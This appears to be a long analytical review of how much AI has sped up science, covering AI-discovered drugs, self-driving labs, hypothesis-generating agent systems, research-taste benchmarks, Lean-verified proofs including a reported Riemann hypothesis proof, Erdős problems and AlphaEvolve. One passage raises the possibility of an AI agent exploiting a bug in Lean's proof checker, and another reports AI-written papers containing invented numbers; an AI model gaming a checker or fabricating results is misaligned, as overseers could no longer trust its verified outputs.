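It is also hard to say which drugs should count as AI-discovered. AI may have found the target, generated the molecule, ranked compounds in an existing library or suggested a new use for an old drug. Jayatunga and colleagues included all of these if the drug came from a company built around AI. Large drug makers use many of the same tools without announcing it, so some of the "conventional" drugs in any comparison were probably developed with AI too.

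More recent counts are larger but less informative about success. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), from a company that sells AI services, cites an analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2026. That analysis found that 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials and 60 of them had completed phase I. A drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it, and "AI-enabled" is a looser label than "AI-discovered". Another analysis that IntuitionLabs cites used the stricter label and found only 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development. Only 24 drugs had a target that AI had discovered.

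Several of the best-known AI drugs have failed:

- DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered trials in 2020 as the first drug its makers described as AI-designed. Exscientia and Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma said the research had taken less than 12 months, compared with a typical four and a half years. They dropped the drug after phase I.
- BEN-2293, BenevolentAI's eczema cream, was safe in phase II but did no better than placebo against itching or inflammation. The company announced the result in 2023 and then cut about half its staff.
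- REC-994, for a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels, came from Recursion, whose robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week according to Scientific American. Early scans looked encouraging, but longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion stopped work on the drug in 2025.

Drugs developed without AI often fail at these stages too, so three failures are not evidence that AI does worse. DSP-1181 does show that the time taken to design a drug is a poor guide to its prospects.

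### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib has come further than any other drug developed with AI involved at every step. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI identified the enzyme TNIK as a target and then generated a molecule to block it. Getting from the search for a target to a preclinical candidate took about 18 months.

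AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports the first trial of rentosertib in patients. Doctors in China gave 17 patients a placebo and three groups of 18 patients the drug, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. They measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally declines in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg once-daily group and fallen by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

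The difference, 119 mL, would matter to patients if it lasted. But the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. Each average therefore has a margin of error of 87.5 or 95.9 mL, and the margin for the difference between them is roughly

$$\sqrt{87.5^2 + 95.9^2} \approx 130 \text{ mL}$$

Since 130 is more than 119, the result is still narrowly consistent with the drug having no effect on lung function. The company also describes the effect as dose-dependent, but two of the three groups took the same total of 60 mg a day, so a trend across the groups is hard to interpret.

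The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about equally common in all groups, which Insilico counts as a success. Serious side effects affected 7 of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day and 3 of the 17 on placebo, but chance could easily produce that difference in such small groups. Liver toxicity was among the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

A much better test, a phase III trial, is under way. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that the trial will give 320 patients at 47 centres in China either rentosertib or a placebo for a year. Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose, so the trial cannot finish before late 2027.

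We can also check the Amdahl calculation against rentosertib's history. Insilico announced the preclinical candidate in February 2021, and the first phase III dose came five years and seven months later. In Paul and colleagues' figures, the same stretch takes five years. AI saved time on the design, as the company claims, and everything afterwards took about as long as usual. Including the search for a target, rentosertib reached phase III in about seven years, compared with nine and a half for a typical drug.

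### Has a regulator approved an AI-discovered drug?

No regulator has approved a drug with both an AI-found target and an AI-generated molecule. Rentosertib is the first such drug to reach phase III, according to McTiernan. Whether regulators have approved a drug that AI played a smaller part in discovering depends on what counts as AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not record whether a company used AI to discover a drug.

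Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the closest to an FDA decision. The agency should rule on it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a head-to-head trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients in 16 weeks, compared with 14% for a rival pill that works on the same protein. This is better evidence of a useful drug than any yet available for rentosertib. But zasocitinib came from physics-based calculations of how tightly slightly different molecules would bind, as IntuitionLabs explains, and its target was already well established. Work on it began around 2016, so it will have taken about 11 years to reach the market if the FDA approves it on time.

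An AI-discovered drug may already have been approved. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) includes lirafugratinib, approved on 23 September for a cancer of the bile ducts. Relay Therapeutics designed it with the help of long computer simulations of how its target protein moves, which revealed a way to block that protein without blocking closely related ones. Lirafugratinib counts as AI-discovered if simulation counts as AI, but probably not if the molecule must have been proposed by a model that learned from data.

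### Self-driving laboratories and the acceleration factor

Chemists can also use AI to choose experiments, and in a self-driving laboratory, robots carry them out. After each round, a program updates its model of how the result depends on the ingredients and conditions, then selects the next experiments. Most of these programs use Bayesian optimisation, which balances testing conditions that are predicted to work well against testing conditions for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

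Researchers measure the benefit with the acceleration factor:

$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{reference}}}{n_{\text{AI}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of experiments each strategy needs to reach the same result, such as a 90% yield. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) collected published values and found a median of 6. The values tended to be higher when there were more ingredients and conditions to vary at once.

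The reference strategy is often random choice, which no competent chemist would use. Suppose that 9 of 1,000 possible recipes are good enough. Someone who tries recipes at random, without repeats, needs on average

$$\frac{1000 + 1}{9 + 1} \approx 100$$

experiments to find one. If the AI needs 10, its acceleration factor is 10. Now suppose that a chemist knows enough to rule out 800 of the bad recipes before starting. Random choice among the remaining 200 takes about 20 experiments on average, and the same AI now has an acceleration factor of 2.

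Published values vary in much the same way. Gongora and colleagues (2020) used a robot to print and crush plastic structures in search of tough ones. They reported that their system needed almost 60 times fewer experiments than a grid search, which tests evenly spaced designs without learning from the results. In *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, Rohr and colleagues (2020) tested learning strategies on four sets of 2,121 catalysts whose performance they had already measured. The best strategies were up to 20 times faster than random choice, but others were substantially slower because the model was a poor match for the goal.

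Shields and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, used a far more realistic reference. They measured the yield of one reaction under all 1,728 combinations of conditions, then turned the data into a game in which 50 expert chemists tried to find the best combination. The chemists' first choices were better than the program's, which started at random. The program caught up within about 15 experiments and did better on average after that. The acceleration factor therefore depends on the goal as well as the reference. It would have been below 1 for a mediocre yield, but was above 1 for the highest yields. The chemists played without their usual colleagues or literature searches, and may do better in their own laboratories.

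An acceleration factor also counts experiments rather than days, so the time saved depends on how long each experiment takes, including setting up the robots and checking the results. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab in Berkeley now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but the dispute over its crystals shows that people can still have a lot of checking to do.

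Some impressive results come from studies that didn't compare the AI with another strategy. In 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds robotic laboratories, reported that an AI agent had run more than 36,000 reactions and made a protein 40% more cheaply than a published benchmark. The saving is useful if it can be repeated elsewhere, but a simpler search program with the same robots and number of reactions might have saved as much.

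### From the laboratory to the market

Materials researchers have begun to say that discovery may no longer be the main bottleneck. *Born-Qualified* (Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) says that laboratories can now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster than before, but the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. A factory may have no equivalent of the equipment that made the first sample, or a recipe that is cheap by the milligram may, at commercial scale, need a large share of the world's supply of some element.

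They blame proxy metrics for much of this. Researchers in the 2000s were excited about lithium-sulphur batteries because sulphur can in theory store 5 to 10 times as much charge as the materials in lithium-ion batteries. Most tests used coin-sized cells and ran for only 50 to 200 charging cycles, although the batteries fade faster after the first 100 or so. In complete batteries, the improvement was about twofold. An AI searching for the highest storage capacity would have found such materials sooner, but they would have had the same problems in the factory.

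*Born-Qualified* presents an argument that grew out of a workshop. It gives no figures for how development times have changed, and most self-driving laboratories are too new to expect their discoveries to have reached the market. Spurgeon and colleagues propose making cost, durability and ease of manufacture part of the search from the start. This might shorten development, but it would require quick laboratory tests that predict how a material will behave after years of use, and for many materials no such test exists.

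## AI systems that propose hypotheses and run studies

A self-driving laboratory looks for the best answer to a question chemists have set. Since 2024, several companies have built systems that also propose the hypothesis, and some of these analyse the data and write the paper too. A good hypothesis can save years of work on bad ones. But checking an idea takes far longer than producing it, and as a result much of the evidence about these systems concerns how promising their ideas look before they are tested.

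### How the systems work

Most of the systems consist of several copies of a language model, called agents, with different instructions. A scientist describes a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a disease. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise and rewrite them. Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on the company's Gemini models, then ranks the hypotheses in a tournament. Two hypotheses at a time compete in a simulated debate, and a model picks the winner. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, in which a hypothesis rated *R*₁ should beat one rated *R*₂ with probability

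$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}$$

A hypothesis rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of the time. Each win raises a hypothesis's rating, and beating a higher-rated opponent raises it more. The system develops the highest-rated hypotheses further.

These ratings measure which hypothesis a language model finds more convincing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes ideas that a panel judges to be new from ideas that prove to be both new and true. It notes that researchers mostly measure the first because nobody can check the second when an idea is proposed.

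It isn't clear that debates between agents help. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes VirSci, a system in which teams of agents produced more novel and feasible hypotheses than single agents. *rTaste* (2026) tested a similar setup against real outcomes. Each model read a recent paper and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments, once as a single researcher and once as a research team. On average, the team's experiments were not measurably better than the single researcher's.

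Some systems only produce a ranked list of hypotheses. Others write code, run experiments on a computer or analyse laboratory data, then draft a report.

### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the bacterium. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria and make their own heads but no tails. The team wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached many species of bacteria. After years of experiments, it found that they use tails from different phages, which lets them attach to different bacteria.

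The team had not yet published this finding when Google asked it to test Co-Scientist. According to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés chose a question that the laboratory had already explored. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) says that the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that the system returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top-ranked explanation matched the team's finding.

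The main objection is that the team had already published much of the answer. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, points to a 2023 paper in which the same group reported that these elements take phage tails. The researchers then thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but later found that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist had the 2023 paper, and may have reached the right answer partly because it did not account for the apparent limit that had held the researchers back.

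Penadés accepts that everything was already published "in different bits" and credits the system with putting the pieces together. He also says the team tried other AI systems and none found the answer, even though some had the paper describing it. This makes it less likely that the answer was obvious from the material. Combining known facts is still a useful part of research, and the more important question is how much time the system would have saved.

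The usual comparison of two days with a decade greatly exaggerates the time saved. The decade included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was right, and Co-Scientist did none of those. The team also wrote the question after it knew the answer. Someone starting in 2015 would have had less literature to draw on and might have asked a less pointed question. A fairer comparison would give several microbiologists who don't know the result the same question, the same references and two days.

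One success is also weak evidence of a general ability. Suppose an expert could list 20 plausible explanations for a puzzle, one of them right. A system that picked five at random would include the right one a quarter of the time and rank it first one time in 20. A clean test would therefore need dozens of questions that laboratories had answered but not yet published, all chosen before anyone ran the system. Someone who had no part in the research should word the questions and leave out references that give the answer away. Judges should compare the AI's hypotheses with those of human experts without knowing which are which. Researchers test AI systems on questions that have already been answered because validating a new hypothesis can take decades, according to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025).

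Google has also tested new hypotheses in the laboratory. Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Scientists chose some of these drugs and found that they inhibited cancer cells in a dish. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results show only that the system, guided by experts, produced candidates with some laboratory support. They don't show how much the system contributed, because the experts picked the drugs. Testing some of its low-ranked suggestions as well, as the halicin team did with antibiotics, would have helped to separate the system's contribution from the experts'.

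In May 2026, Google DeepMind published its Co-Scientist research in *Nature* and began offering the system to individual researchers. Wider use should produce more cases, but successes will be easier to find than failures unless users report both.

### Robin and Kosmos

FutureHouse's Robin proposes hypotheses and analyses laboratory results. In *Robin* (2025), FutureHouse describes using it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste (phagocytosis) and proposed drugs that might do this. Humans tested the drugs on cells, then Robin analysed the data and suggested another round of tests. The most effective drug in that round was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

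Ripasudil is a ROCK inhibitor, a type of drug that other researchers had already suggested for wet AMD, a related form of the disease, and for other retinal disorders. FutureHouse acknowledges this but says Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD because of their effect on phagocytosis. If so, the idea is new in a narrow sense, much like Insilico's DDR1 inhibitor. An eye specialist who knew the earlier work might have thought of it quickly. Better phagocytosis in a dish also doesn't mean that the drug would protect a patient's sight.

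Robin also needed more human help than the phrase "automating scientific discovery" in its paper's subtitle might suggest. FutureHouse says its data-analysis agent relied heavily on instructions from experts to produce reliable results. A fair estimate of the time saved would have to include the time spent writing those instructions.

Kosmos, a later system from the FutureHouse spinout Edison Scientific, works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, alternating between analyzing the data and reading the literature. In *Kosmos* (2025), experts checked 102 statements sampled from the system's reports and judged 79.4% accurate. They judged 85.5% of the statements about data analysis and 82.1% of those about the literature to be accurate, but only 57.9% of the interpretations, in which Kosmos combined its findings into a conclusion.

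The last figure represents 11 of 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 80%. It still matters most for claims of discovery, because a discovery is usually an interpretation. If about two in five conclusions may be wrong, a scientist has to check them all, which takes back some of the time Kosmos saved. The method may also have slightly overstated accuracy. When an expert was unsure because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the team clarified it or added information and asked again, whereas ordinary users would have to sort out such statements themselves.

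Edison Scientific highlights seven discoveries by Kosmos and says that three of them reproduced findings the system had not seen while it was running. The three reproductions are useful checks, similar to the Penadés test but in several fields. However, the team selected the examples, so we can't tell from them how many runs produced nothing of value.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

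Controlled experiments avoid this selection problem. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of them, 49 wrote ideas for new projects, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. The team used a language model to standardise the writing style so that it wouldn't reveal the source, and 79 experts then rated the ideas without knowing who or what had written them.

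The experts rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The human baseline was probably a bit weak, since most writers came up with their idea on the spot and few thought it was among their best. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated on each topic were distinct.

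In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 43 experts to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on an idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The AI ideas' overall score fell by about two points out of 10 from the proposal stage, while the human ideas' score fell by well under one. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures, though not by enough to rule out chance.

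The blind ratings measured how attractive the proposals were, which was a poor guide to how the projects would turn out. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method improved results and whether the experiments were rigorous, which is hard to judge from a proposal. Because the assignment was random, weaker researchers are unlikely to be the reason the AI's ideas did worse. The result applies to a 2024 model in one field, and newer models may well have better ideas.

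Experts spent more than 4,300 hours testing those 43 ideas, but a language model can generate as many in minutes. *Conjecture machines* calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question these systems raise for policymakers and funders. If people still have to test the ideas, generating more of them speeds up research only when the AI can also pick out the good ones.

Another weakness of novelty ratings is that reviewers may not know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one, without credit. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed these cases. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to assume that each document was plagiarised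 and search for its source, so the experts found more than ordinary reviewers would. A similar search of human proposals would probably find some borrowing too, and the 24% figure would be more informative with that comparison.

### The AI Scientist

The Japanese company Sakana AI went further and automated the whole process for studies in machine learning, where every experiment runs on a computer. Its AI Scientist proposes an idea, searches for similar papers, writes and runs the code, drafts a manuscript and reviews it. According to Scientific American, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the system had written a paper without human involvement.

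In 2025 the team submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The system can therefore sometimes produce a paper that passes human review, though workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does. Fujimura (2026) points out in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that in such demonstrations humans chose the research area and which outputs to show. One in three therefore overestimates how often the system's papers would pass.

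*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) is an independent test of the system's first version. Five of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors. It labelled well-known techniques as novel, apparently because its literature search was little more than a keyword search. Its papers had a median of five references, and some contained invented numbers or placeholder text. Each paper cost only about $6 to $15 and took a few hours of human work, so a researcher could afford many bad papers for each good one if telling them apart were also inexpensive.

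Fujimura built a newer system from an off-the-shelf coding agent and reported every run, which avoids selective reporting. The agent chose its own research question, and a model from a different company reran each study from its records before the agent revised the paper. All five runs produced a paper whose results could be recomputed, a much lower failure rate than Beel and colleagues found. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level, but no human experts rated them. Humans also still influenced the choice of question. During development, changes to one or two sentences about the research area coincided with large shifts in the topics the agent chose.

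### Can models tell good research from bad?

Choosing well among research ideas would save much of the time now spent testing them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models do this for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The team used these scores to build 92 pairs of proposals, each with a clear favourite. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

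With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score 60% or more about one time in 25. Baig and colleagues tested many models, so the best one could reach that score by luck. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The researchers' judgments are an unreliable standard, though. Before discussion, their estimated agreement was only 53%. It reached 77% after the team kept only strongly held preferences and pairs whose scores were far apart. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might also be right. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the humans nor Fable 5 could form a considered opinion, because the humans had about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 did little reasoning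 and had no web search.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six AI models read literature from up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the team compared with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the communities' broad directions but did far worse at matching their concrete approaches. This fits the execution study, in which ideas that sounded good often failed in the details. But the comparison also counts an excellent idea as a miss if nobody pursued it in 2026.

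Models do much better when they can learn from experiments as they go. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight new problems in AI research. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate coding agent did the programming, the same one for every model. The score is a compute multiplier, which is the computing the best expert used to reach a given result divided by the computing the model used. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would need about 17 processor-hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

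This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can plan research better than experts, because experimental results determine the score. The baseline was also demanding, because it used the best of at least two expert attempts at each problem. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage is probably real but might be small. Sherburn has kept the problems private so that future models can't train on them, which also makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

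The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months. The two rates can differ because progress on a problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose that each doubling of computing adds five points to an expert's score. A model that finishes five points ahead of the expert then has a multiplier of 2, because the expert would need twice the computing to match it, and a model that finishes ten points ahead has a multiplier of 4. A forecast based on the multiplier would therefore show much faster progress than one based on the scores, even though both come from the same experiments.

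*TasteVal* also gave the models a fixed problem and a clear measure of success, and each experiment returned a result within hours or days. *TASTE* asked them to judge a proposal in advance, with no experiments to learn from. A biologist choosing a drug target is in a situation closer to the one in *TASTE*, because they may not learn whether the choice was right until a phase II trial years later.

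## Proofs and programs that a computer can check

A mathematician can have a computer check a complete formal proof within hours or days, and a programmer can run a new program and time it. AI results in these fields are the easiest to trust because outsiders can repeat the check instead of taking the developer's word. However, the computer checks only what people tell it to check, and the check doesn't show whether the result is new or how much time the AI saved.

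### How Lean checks a proof

Proofs on paper skip steps that an expert reader can fill in. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, requires every step to follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem by fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules. Authors can postpone a step by typing "sorry", as Abramov (2025) does in *The Math Is Haunted* to "prove" that 2 = 2. Lean records the gap, so anyone who lists the theorem's assumptions will see it.

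Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem seems easy to write down: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

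$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A Lean statement of the theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof. A similar mistake in stating another hard theorem could make the formal version trivial to prove.

Lean code sometimes proves a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models. Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

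A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In that case, the Lean check supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

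### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots$$

and extends to almost all complex numbers *s*. The function is zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. This puts a tight limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) is the standard estimate of that number, then for every *x* above 2,657

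$$|\pi(x) - \text{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by at most 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code.

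Several checkers then accepted the proof. Using more than one helps because a bug in one kernel might let a false proof through, and AI models had helped people find several such bugs earlier in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one response to such bugs, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but the precaution takes little effort.

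Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, which passed the same kinds of check. The theorem and a generalisation to a larger family of functions are both proved.

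People don't yet understand the proof well. Rubinstein's 265-page guide rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that this one has not. Mathematicians can still use the theorem at once, since many papers begin by assuming it. But they had also hoped that a proof would bring new methods for other problems, and they won't get those methods from this one until someone can explain it.

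### How much time did the AI save?

A few months before the announcement, Claude had tried to resolve the Riemann hypothesis on request and failed. It found a related theorem instead, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported at the time that nobody had made any progress on the hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that an AI proved a weaker version in October and that human experts have since worked through the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's own timeline, which runs for 41 days, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished generalisation on 16 November.

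Alpöge's guidance seems to have mattered a great deal. By his account, he had the idea of combining two techniques from a simpler setting and steered the work to the right version of the real problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says the result seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs. Marcus (2026), in the sceptical *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model to other mathematicians or having it work alone.

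OpenAI's October papers took far less effort per result. Its models worked for an average of three hours on each, according to the company's figures in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Torres notes Quanta's report that most of the results came from a single prompt. The three-hour average covers only the successes, and the effort per proof would be higher if it included the problems the models tried and failed to solve.

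It is hard to estimate how long mathematicians would have needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. They had failed for 167 years, which suggests that the AI saved decades. Earlier forecasts are little help, because they were for a world with AI and were badly wrong. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035 a week before the announcement. One mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, had already written a 940-page draft proof without AI, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If Masullo can repair it, the AI may have saved only a few years.

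There is better evidence that AI accelerates turning a known proof into Lean. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres, says it took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. These are different theorems, but Buzzard had begun formalising Fermat's Last Theorem by hand in 2024, with five years of funding and a plan to take many older results for granted. So the AI was clearly faster at this step, although it relied on the human work already in Mathlib. Ordinary mathematicians now benefit too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

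### The Erdős problems

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is new. This limit mattered in a dispute over problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than a thousand of them on his website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

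Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found the answers in existing papers. Weil deleted the post. The mathematics was correct, so even a perfect proof checker would have found no error.

The searches were still useful, because some of the papers were old or obscure and finding them could save a mathematician months of work on a solved problem. But finding old answers speeds up work only on problems that somebody has already solved, so it supports a very different forecast from the one people drew from the post.

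AI began to solve open Erdős problems soon afterwards. In January 2026, people using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs, solved problem 728, which is about when one product of factorials divides another. The same month, a GPT-5.2 proof of problem 281 looked new until mathematicians noticed that the answer followed from two theorems published decades earlier.

Google DeepMind measured how often this happens. Its researchers ran a Gemini-based system on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and experts graded 200 of the candidate solutions:

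| Result of the grading | Solutions |
|---|---:|
| Graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new as well | 5 |

A checker that tested only correctness would have passed all 63 solutions. Fifty of them relied on loose or mistaken wording of the problem, and eight of the other 13 were already in the literature. Fewer than five may be new, since an expert can miss an obscure paper. The researchers thought these problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them, rather than because they were hard.

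That explanation doesn't fit the result of May 2026. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can have five such pairs out of six if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. He conjectured in 1946 that for large *n* the number grows only slightly faster than *n* itself. Many mathematicians had worked on the problem before an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta, says that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but that no human should get credit for the solution.

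### AlphaEvolve's faster programs

Programs are harder to check than proofs because a test covers only the inputs someone tries. But their speed is easy to measure, which makes them a good target for automated search. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system for improving programs. An engineer supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose changes, the scoring program runs each new version, and AlphaEvolve builds on the ones that score best.

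Google reported gains on its own systems:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google had used the rule for more than a year.
- A kernel for multiplying matrices ran 23% faster on average. (A kernel in this sense is a short program that does one basic calculation on an AI chip, and has nothing to do with Lean's kernel.)
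- The faster kernel cut the training time of Gemini by 1%.

The last two figures describe the same improvement. If a kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it saves a fraction 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%, of the time it used to take. For the whole training run to save 1%, the kernel's share of the original time, *p*, must satisfy

$$0.19\,p = 0.01$$

which gives *p* ≈ 5%. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time at all would make training only about 1.06 times faster. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it shortens a 100-day training run by one day.

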